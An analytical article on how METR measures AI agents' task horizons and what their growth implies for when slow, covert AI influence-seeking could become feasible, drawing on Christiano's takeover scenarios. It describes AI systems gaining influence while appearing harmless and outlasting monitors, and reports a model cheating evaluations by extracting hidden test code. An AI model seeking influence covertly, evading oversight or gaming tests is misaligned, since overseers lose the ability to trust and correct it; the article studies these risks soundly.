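# What the growth of AI agents' task horizons says about when slow, covert influence-seeking becomes feasible

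## What slow influence-seeking is, and why task length bears on it

In writing on AI risk, influence-seeking means gaining resources, access, trust or control because they serve many later goals, whatever the assigned task. An AI system that manages a firm's servers would be seeking influence if it also collected passwords it didn't need, since passwords would help with almost anything it did later. When influence-seeking is slow and covert, the gains come in small steps over months or years and are hard to reverse by the time anyone objects.

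Whether a system could keep that up depends in part on how long a task it can complete without going wrong, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured since 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time (the agent's 50% horizon). A few years ago the best systems managed only tasks that take a person minutes. METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays them from the news site The Information, says the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours and a working month about 160, so at that rate month-long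 tasks are two doublings, or about seven months, away. Extending the trend to the length of a slow covert effort would give a date, but not necessarily a reliable one.

### Christiano's account

The best-known account of slow AI failure is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano argues against the stock picture of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard. In the first part, he argues that machine learning will make people far better at reaching goals they can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at reaching what they really want, such as less crime, until human judgement has little influence on where society goes.

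The second part is about patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. If such a pattern appears in a large system and nothing competes with it or suppresses it, it can come to dominate what the system does. Christiano thinks machine learning could produce such patterns because training searches through a vast number of policies (rules for turning what a system observes into what it does) and keeps those that score well on some objective. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world well, some of them may seek influence. Those would score well too, because developers deploy policies that do well in training, and deployment brings influence. Nobody could use the score alone to tell such a policy from one that simply does what its developers wanted.

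Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. He worries because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal the makers intended is a narrow target. But training makes small changes to policies that already work, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour while systems are still too crude for influence-seeking to improve their scores. He takes only limited comfort from this, because if systems later become sophisticated enough while still understanding the goal imperfectly, becoming more influence-seeking raises their scores just as well as understanding the goal better. He concludes that it is very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default, and possible, though less likely, that it appears almost every time even when developers work hard to prevent it. These conclusions rest on an argument about what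 a selection process would favour, not on experiments.

Influence-seeking is hard to remove once it has emerged. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence, and a careless test for niceness can make the problem worse. Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". They work as long as the overseers understand more than the system they monitor. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, other AI systems have to do much of the monitoring, and they are also under pressure to seek influence.

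*What failure looks like* describes a long quiet period. Early on, influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They sell services and earn money for themselves and their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Occasionally one fails visibly. For example, an automated corporation takes the money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. People broadly understand the danger but cannot tell how large it is, and fixes are expensive. If they are good at catching small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized failure that would have prompted them to act.

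Eventually, society reaches a point where it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. A system that used to gain by behaving well now gains more by securing its position in the aftermath. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. He also allows for a version without any visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens. In either case, the length of task an agent can handle matters mainly during the earlier, quiet period, when the agent still has something to hide and people can still stop it.

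### Sudden takeover, and loss of control that nobody intends

Christiano himself now stresses a quicker route. In public lectures in November 2026, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that a person would have about as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Speaking to Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) arriving within that year at roughly one in three if developers do not slow down, because AI systems would by then be speeding up AI research. He treats these numbers as subjective opinion, with no model or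 track record behind them.

Takeover in this sense is an outcome, and slowly accumulating influence could be one way to reach it. A system far more capable than every human defender has little need for a slow campaign. A system only about as capable as the people around it has to go unnoticed for a long time and keep its plans organized throughout, so task horizons matter for this route. If Christiano's current odds are right, sudden takeover may well come first, and the date when the slow kind becomes feasible would matter less than it seemed to in 2019.

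People could also lose control without any system seeking it. Christiano's pages on easily measured goals describe one way this could happen, and the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* discusses the same possibility. Firms and governments might hand over one decision after another because a machine does the job better or more cheaply, then find that they can no longer take the decisions back. Longer horizons may speed this up by widening the range of work worth handing over, but it doesn't require any agent to sustain a hidden effort to the end.

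### Agents, and three clocks

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It acts, sees the result and acts again. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, keeps notes and manages the loop. Claude Code and Codex are scaffolds that many programmers use. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations in one run. For an agent fixing a bug, the trajectory might include reading a file, editing it, running the program, seeing an error and editing again.

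People measure the length of such work in three ways and often confuse them. Human time is how long a skilled person with little prior context needs for the task. Running time is how long the agent works on it, and calendar time is how much time passes between start and finish. If a task takes two hours of human time, an agent four times as fast as a person needs thirty minutes of running time. If the agent has to wait three days for a manager's approval halfway through, the calendar time is about three days.

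METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explicitly says that a horizon is not the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might do them much faster.

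Running time makes for more striking announcements, but it doesn't show how much work an agent has done. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by late 2025, Anthropic had said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a whole app in the style of the workplace chat program Slack. A run of that length might contain work that would take a human weeks, or only an afternoon's worth if the agent spent most of the time making no progress.

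Slow influence-seeking takes calendar time, however fast the agent is, because trust builds over quarters, auditors come once a year, and nobody can hurry a budget round. If an agent adds a small unneeded permission to its own account every week for six months, and each addition would take a person half an hour, the whole effort amounts to about 13 hours of human work. A full-time campaign over the same six months amounts to about 960 hours.

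### The inference in six premises

With the clocks kept apart, the argument from the trend to a date runs as follows.

1. Agents complete tasks of length L. Here L has to be human time, at a reliability that a covert effort could live with, on the kinds of work such an effort involves. METR's usual figure is for even odds on mostly software tasks, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

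2. L grows at a known rate. The best measured horizon has to double in a roughly steady time, and the tests have to be hard enough to register it. In May 2026 METR put a notice on its results that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had; the November figures, according to Faisal, draw on an updated set with much longer ones.

3. The growth continues. The doubling has to hold beyond the range where anyone has measured it, right up to the date in question. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a year-long horizon lies a factor of 50 beyond a working week.

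4. Success on tests carries over to gaining influence. An agent has to do about as well when the goal is vague, other people react and one mistake can end the effort as it does when a program checks the answer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, turns METR's own list of caveats against it: none of the tasks in METR's original study involved other autonomous agents, and very few punished mistakes. Inside one AI company the figures are certainly lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts agents' success in October at 46% on research tasks of two to four human hours and 35% on those of four to eight. OpenAI did not pick or score its tasks as METR does, so the gap between a few hours and a working week is not a clean measurement, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data to show that extrapolated horizons badly overstate what agents do in real work.

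5. An influence effort of M months needs a horizon of about M months. This holds only if the effort fills those months with full-time work, and only if it is one piece of work that nobody could usefully split. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. Its model of a long task is the debugging of a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A covert effort would have to resemble the debugging.

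6. The effort stays undetected. The chance per month that someone notices and stops it has to be low enough for the effort to last all M months. In Christiano's terms, the immune system must already have lost its advantage over this particular agent.

If all six premises hold, we can calculate a date by which an agent could carry out a slow, covert effort lasting M months. But a false premise could move that date in either direction. If tests overstate what agents can do, the date moves later. If the effort can be divided into short pieces that the agent can resume from its notes, a much shorter horizon is enough, and the date moves earlier, possibly into the past. If monitoring catches nearly every effort within weeks, there is no such date, however long the horizon.

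The six premises concern what an agent could carry through if it tried, and they give no reason to think that any system would try. Christiano's argument about training addresses whether systems would be motivated to seek influence, but he left open how often this would happen. A date by which agents could carry out slow influence-seeking is therefore not a forecast that any will do so then. In his account, motive does depend partly on ability, since training would reward influence-seeking only once systems were able enough for it to improve their scores. But behaving well through a training run may require much less ability than keeping a scheme going for half a year among people who might notice.

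A reader of Christiano could object that this inference assumes one agent holding a plan together for months, whereas the patterns Christiano describes spread by selection. Firms keep the systems that bring in money, copy them, give them more to do and drop the rest. Influence then accumulates in systems with whatever traits make firms keep them, much as antibiotic resistance builds up among bacteria without any of them planning it. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside a single computer or across a messy economy of interacting agents. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers that are together much more powerful than humans. Eventually people cannot roll back the workers' changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI workers, opposes it. Each worker could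 have a task horizon of one afternoon. If influence accumulates this way, it may not require a long horizon, and the trend in task length could be used to date only efforts that a single agent has to hold together.

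## How the length of task an agent can complete is measured

The first premise requires a task length in human time, and most of the figures people use for this come from one procedure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an agent on each task several times, and fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the people needed.

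David Rein, one of the researchers, explained the reason for this design to Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so models go from failing most of it to passing most of it, and researchers then have to build a harder one. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets researchers compare a model from 2019 with a current one on the same scale.

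### The tasks

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66, which are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, because the earliest models failed all the longer tasks.

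In one of the shortest tasks, the agent has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a trading program run about 30 times faster while keeping all its functions intact. In one RE-Bench problem, the agent gets a language model with part of its internal vocabulary table scrambled and has to recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

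A program scores every attempt. Kwa and colleagues convert graded scores to pass or fail using a threshold. For HCAST, the threshold is the target that the human also had to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14.

### The human times

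The people who supply the times, whom METR calls baseliners, are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. About half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded (286 of 558).

A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. Some attempts take much longer than the rest, and the geometric mean reduces their effect on the result. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about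 25% longer.

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set. Researchers estimated the length of the others, sometimes with an expert's help. Rein told Filan he thought METR had only an estimate for a task in which the agent has to find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code.

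METR (2026) later analysed its own modelling choices to check how reliable such numbers are. About 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, which METR had to infer from the average of several attempts, and about 80% of the researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore quite easily be a four-hour task. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times, because those are disproportionately tasks whose times came out too high. When METR tried a statistical correction on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, the model's 50% horizon fell by 25 to 40%. But the correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

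### From success rates to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR now does six runs, each up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work. What remains is a success rate for each task, and the researchers fit this formula to those rates:

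S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and S is one half, whatever β is. The formula is a logistic curve with the logarithm of time on the horizontal axis, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

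Take an invented agent that makes six runs on each of ten tasks at four different lengths, or 60 runs per length.

| Task length | Passes out of 60 | Success rate | Odds of success | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 51 | 85% | 5.7 | 85% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 67% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 4 hours | 24 | 40% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 16 hours | 11 | 18% | 0.22 | 18% |

The odds are passes divided by failures, and under the formula they equal (h/t)^β. Each time the task length quadruples, the odds fall by a factor of about 3, so 4^β is about 3 and β is a little under 0.8. The odds are 2 at one hour and 0.67 at four hours, so they equal 1 at some length between the two. The observed passes and failures are most probable when h is 2.4 hours and β is 0.78. This agent's 50% horizon is therefore 2.4 hours, although nobody gave it a task of that length.

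The same two numbers, h and β, also determine the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, the horizon is 24 minutes, a sixth of the 50% horizon. The real agents that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

Some tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so the researchers weight each task in a family of n variants by 1/√n when they fit the curve. To find the margin of error, they refit the curve thousands of times on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The interval was so wide because the method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes, and this model passed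 some of the hardest ones METR had.

Since one curve has to fit tasks of every length, results on short tasks can change the estimate for long ones. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This lowered the 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

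### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a newcomer two hours. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If those ratios held generally, two hours on METR's scale would be 7 to 24 minutes of an insider's work. An estimate of how long a covert effort inside a company would take an experienced employee would therefore have to be multiplied by a similar factor before comparing it with a horizon. The sample is tiny, but Naam also cites an estimated gap of up to ten times between METR's task lengths and a specialist's times.

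The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon comes largely from differences between tasks rather than from chance on each attempt. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed tasks, but the agent would probably keep failing the tasks it failed on every run. So an agent whose horizon matches the length of a plan may be quite reliable at that plan or unable to carry it out, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone.

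METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, and it applies the same rule to a search for a few facts in ten million words. Without this rule, an agent's measured horizon would depend on how problems were grouped into tasks. An agent that solves 99% of one-hour problems has a horizon far above one hour. But if a thousand of those problems counted as one task that required every answer to be right, it would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts and would appear to be hopeless at thousand-hour tasks.

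METR's definition says a task can't be "trivially split", which leaves room for judgement. Software projects can usually be divided to some extent with extra coordination, and so can a scheme to collect passwords. The definition is also unclear for work that lasts months. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person. A slow covert effort would be closer to working alone, since nobody who knew its real aim would be correcting it.

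### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

One visible mistake could end a covert effort, so the relevant horizon may be the one at 99% reliability or higher. For the invented agent above, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 24 seconds. But the shortest task in that example took 15 minutes, so this figure comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the middle of the data and the extremes separately.

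METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails one task in a hundred would fail about three of those 300, which is barely enough to estimate its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. This is a guess about growth and doesn't show how long the high-reliability horizons are.

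Marcus's main complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is the lack of such figures. When commentators announced in May 2026 that a new model was too capable for METR's tasks to measure, he replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks left plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%. He argues that reliability has been the central weakness of these systems, and that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it. METR largely agrees on the practical point, writing in its own note that some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

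### Disputes over the human times

Witkin thinks the human completion times are bad enough to invalidate the whole measurement. He divides the 286 successful attempts by the 97 HCAST tasks and gets about three people per task, recruited mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. He argues that nobody can generalize from three acquaintances to software engineers at large. METR also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. If they did work slowly, the tasks would look longer than they are, and the agents' measured time horizons would be too long.

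The bonuses that Witkin himself describes weaken the pay argument. Someone who completed a task earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and someone who beat everyone else earned the full rate times that average. On a task averaging four hours, at $75 an hour, those bonuses are worth $150 and $300. Working slowly for an extra hour brings in $75 but puts the larger bonus at risk. Kwa and colleagues think the scheme had the opposite effect, encouraging people to guess quickly or give up on hard tasks and move on to ones where they expected to earn more. METR's listed times exclude those failures and include only people quick enough to finish, so long tasks may take longer than listed. If METR measured its baseliners the way it measures agents, their 50% horizon would be about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.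 The researchers consider that figure artificially low because of the same incentive to guess or give up.

With only three people per task, the time estimate for any one task is imprecise. On METR's estimate of the noise, the average of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length four times in five. Over a hundred tasks, much of that random error averages out of the growth rate, but a bias shared by all the baseliners does not. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its pool, and says its other conventions could also have shifted the results by more than a quarter. It defends its method on the grounds that it cares most about the rate of growth and that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If every listed time were double the true time, every horizon would also be doubled, and the date on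 which agents reach a given length would move by one doubling time.

That defence fails if the bias grows with task length. METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. Anyone extending the trend to months relies on these tasks. Switching to other benchmarks doesn't obviously help, as Witkin argued in a discussion at Transformer, because many of their horizons also rest on annotators' guesses.

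Witkin also suspects that models were trained on some of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could confirm in METR's data, 11 had public solutions. METR recalculated its horizons without the few dozen tasks that it lists as public, and most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the recalculation left out the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects instead that a few tasks strongly affect estimates near the top of the range.

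Marcus and Ernest Davis raise a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). They praise the tasks but call the vertical axis arbitrary. The time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. They argue that one could assemble one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take them 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 might score 50% on both.

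An experiment by Kwa and colleagues supports them. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the researchers made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and removing a hint about which report to look in. The time humans took rose from 24 minutes to 53, which made the task about twice as hard by METR's measure. But the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%, because the hint had led it to search for a file name that didn't exist.

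Rein answers, in his conversation with Filan, that human time is meant to capture something closer to how many actions a task takes, and to leave out how much expertise it requires. Models can solve olympiad mathematics problems and still fail at errands, so a scale based on how few people can solve a problem misses much of what models can't do. Across the original tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. That is good evidence that the measure works on the kind of task METR collected, but Marcus and Davis are right that another collection could give the same model a very different horizon. METR itself found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required using a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon therefore describes how an agent performs on a particular set of tasks, and nobody has yet published one for tasks that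 resemble gaining influence in secret.

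## How fast the measured horizon has grown

The second premise depends on how fast the horizon has grown. METR has measured models released since 2019, and the table starts with GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI made the GPT models and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models. Each interval is METR's 95% range.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
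| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
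| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The first five rows come from METR's January 2026 results for its enlarged set of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR calls the original set of 170 tasks TH1. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is the later one that Lee gives. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, along with its warning about values above 16 hours, so 16 hours is a floor for that model. The last row is the least reliable, because Faisal took the figure from The Information and "about a work week" is a round figure with no margin of error.

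The series also has gaps, because METR publishes a horizon only when it has the staff time to produce an estimate and is confident in the result. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### How the starting date changes the doubling time

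METR estimates the doubling time from the models that were the best at their release. It plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line means that the horizon grows by the same factor over equal periods, and the doubling time is how long the fitted horizon takes to grow by a factor of two.

| Models included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Growth per year on TH1.1 |
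|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

On the same tasks, starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time, because the longer line averages slow early growth with faster recent growth. Lee's list of rounded horizons shows the acceleration. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, doubling every 6.3 months. It reached three hours with GPT-5 eight months later, doubling every 3.7 months, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 six months after that, doubling every three months.

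Growth may have sped up around 2024, and if it did, the recent rate is the better guide to the near future. But the recent rate is based on the fewest models. The whole TH1.1 fit uses 11 leading models, some of them from 2023, so the fit that starts in 2024 uses fewer than 11, and METR reported no interval for it.

A few releases can substantially change a trend fitted to a short period. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a reasonably compelling possibility. GPT-5's measured horizon was just over two hours on the original tasks, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much. By the end of the year, METR had added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at just under three hours and Claude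 Opus 4.5 at nearly five. The following January, METR's fit from 2024 onwards, still on the original tasks, gave a doubling time of 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025.

METR prefers the straight line on a log scale because, in its March 2025 paper, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than linear growth did, and also better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date. Most of the models that make growth look faster came out after that comparison, so it gives little evidence about whether the line has since begun to bend upwards. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. Early in an S-curve, small differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling, so the past series can't show where growth would level off either.

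### New tasks and a corrected mistake

When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Over the 29 months between those two models, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new ones, doubling every 4.9 months.

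METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty and therefore follow a slightly different trend. As METR points out, the new doubling time lies inside the interval of the old one, but this is weak reassurance because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were in both sets. The agreement at 196 days for the full period is also weak reassurance, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

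METR also changed the software that runs its evaluations when it enlarged the task set. On the original tasks, the new software changed individual models' measured horizons by up to about a third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o went from nine minutes to six. On the enlarged set, METR ran three models with both programs, and each model's two results were within a few minutes of each other, so the software probably explains little of the change in the trend.

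In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve-fitting that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. According to METR's later analysis of its modelling choices, the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's earlier estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. The corrected value of 12 hours is 17% lower, a loss of about a quarter of a doubling.

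A correction of this size affects a short trend more than a long one. Over the almost three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time from 4.4 months to 4.6. Over the ten months from o3 to Opus 4.6, it lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 months to 3.9. Both calculations use the earlier model's January value. The January fits in the table predate the correction, so the 89-day figure in particular is probably a little too short.

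The newest figure, a doubling about every 3.6 months, comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, as reported by Faisal. He compares it with a doubling about every four months on the original chart, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the same figure for that chart. However, METR's original trend was seven months, and four months is close to the later fit that starts in 2023. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is faster than January's fit from 2023 and slower than its fit from 2024. We can't tell from it whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because it is quoted without its starting date and comes from a different task set with longer tasks. It does suggest that the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year in late 2026.

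The 80% horizon has grown more slowly over the longer record. On the chart that Naam reproduces, it rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. That is roughly 12 doublings in six years, or one every six months, close to METR's full-period rate for the 50% horizon. Like METR's rate, this average includes the slow early years, so it doesn't settle which rate applies now.

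### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR noted in January that even the enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Most of the longer tasks in the enlarged set have only estimated human completion times.

The measured horizon can depend heavily on a few results. In a made-up case, an agent attempts 30 tasks that each take people eight hours, and its fitted curve is as steep as that of the invented agent in the previous section (β = 0.78). If the agent passes 18 of the tasks, its horizon is about 13 hours. With 21 passes the horizon is 24 hours, and with 24 passes it is 47 hours. Passing three more tasks nearly doubles the horizon each time, although the agent has attempted nothing longer than eight hours. If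 the tasks actually take people six hours, all three horizons are a quarter shorter.

METR's intervals have widened as models have passed more of its tasks. The top of the interval is 2.7 times the bottom for o3, 4.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6. A factor of 13 is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of growth at 3.6 months per doubling. Rein wrote about these results on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 measured at twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which had led two months before. Lee concludes that this apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

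Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest. Every model attempts the same tasks, so an unusually easy long task raises the estimates for all the strong models together. Claude Opus 4.6 could well be better than Opus 4.5 even though their intervals overlap. The strongest models' horizons in hours are still in doubt, and estimating when a covert effort becomes feasible requires both those horizons and their growth rate.

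The November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with some open-ended tasks on which models did worse. Adding longer tasks was the right response, because models were starting to pass the original test outright and a measured horizon of a working week would have meant very little without them. But timing several professionals on week-long tasks is expensive, and where METR relies on estimated times, the task lengths can still be inaccurate. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

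An indirect estimate gives a similar length. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Among the models METR had measured, a rise of about five points on a similar index, from the research group Epoch AI, went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. This kind of conversion extends METR's scale to models that METR has not tested, but it assumes that the old relationship still holds and can't confirm that the scale was right.

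### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

In June 2026, a single scoring decision changed the measured horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by more than a factor of 20. METR (2026) tested Sol on the TH1.1 tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. Sol sometimes put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

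METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Under the usual rule, Sol's task horizon is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and behind that of Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is nearly seven working weeks. That is about 4.6 doublings above its horizon under the usual rule, or 16 months of growth at the November rate.

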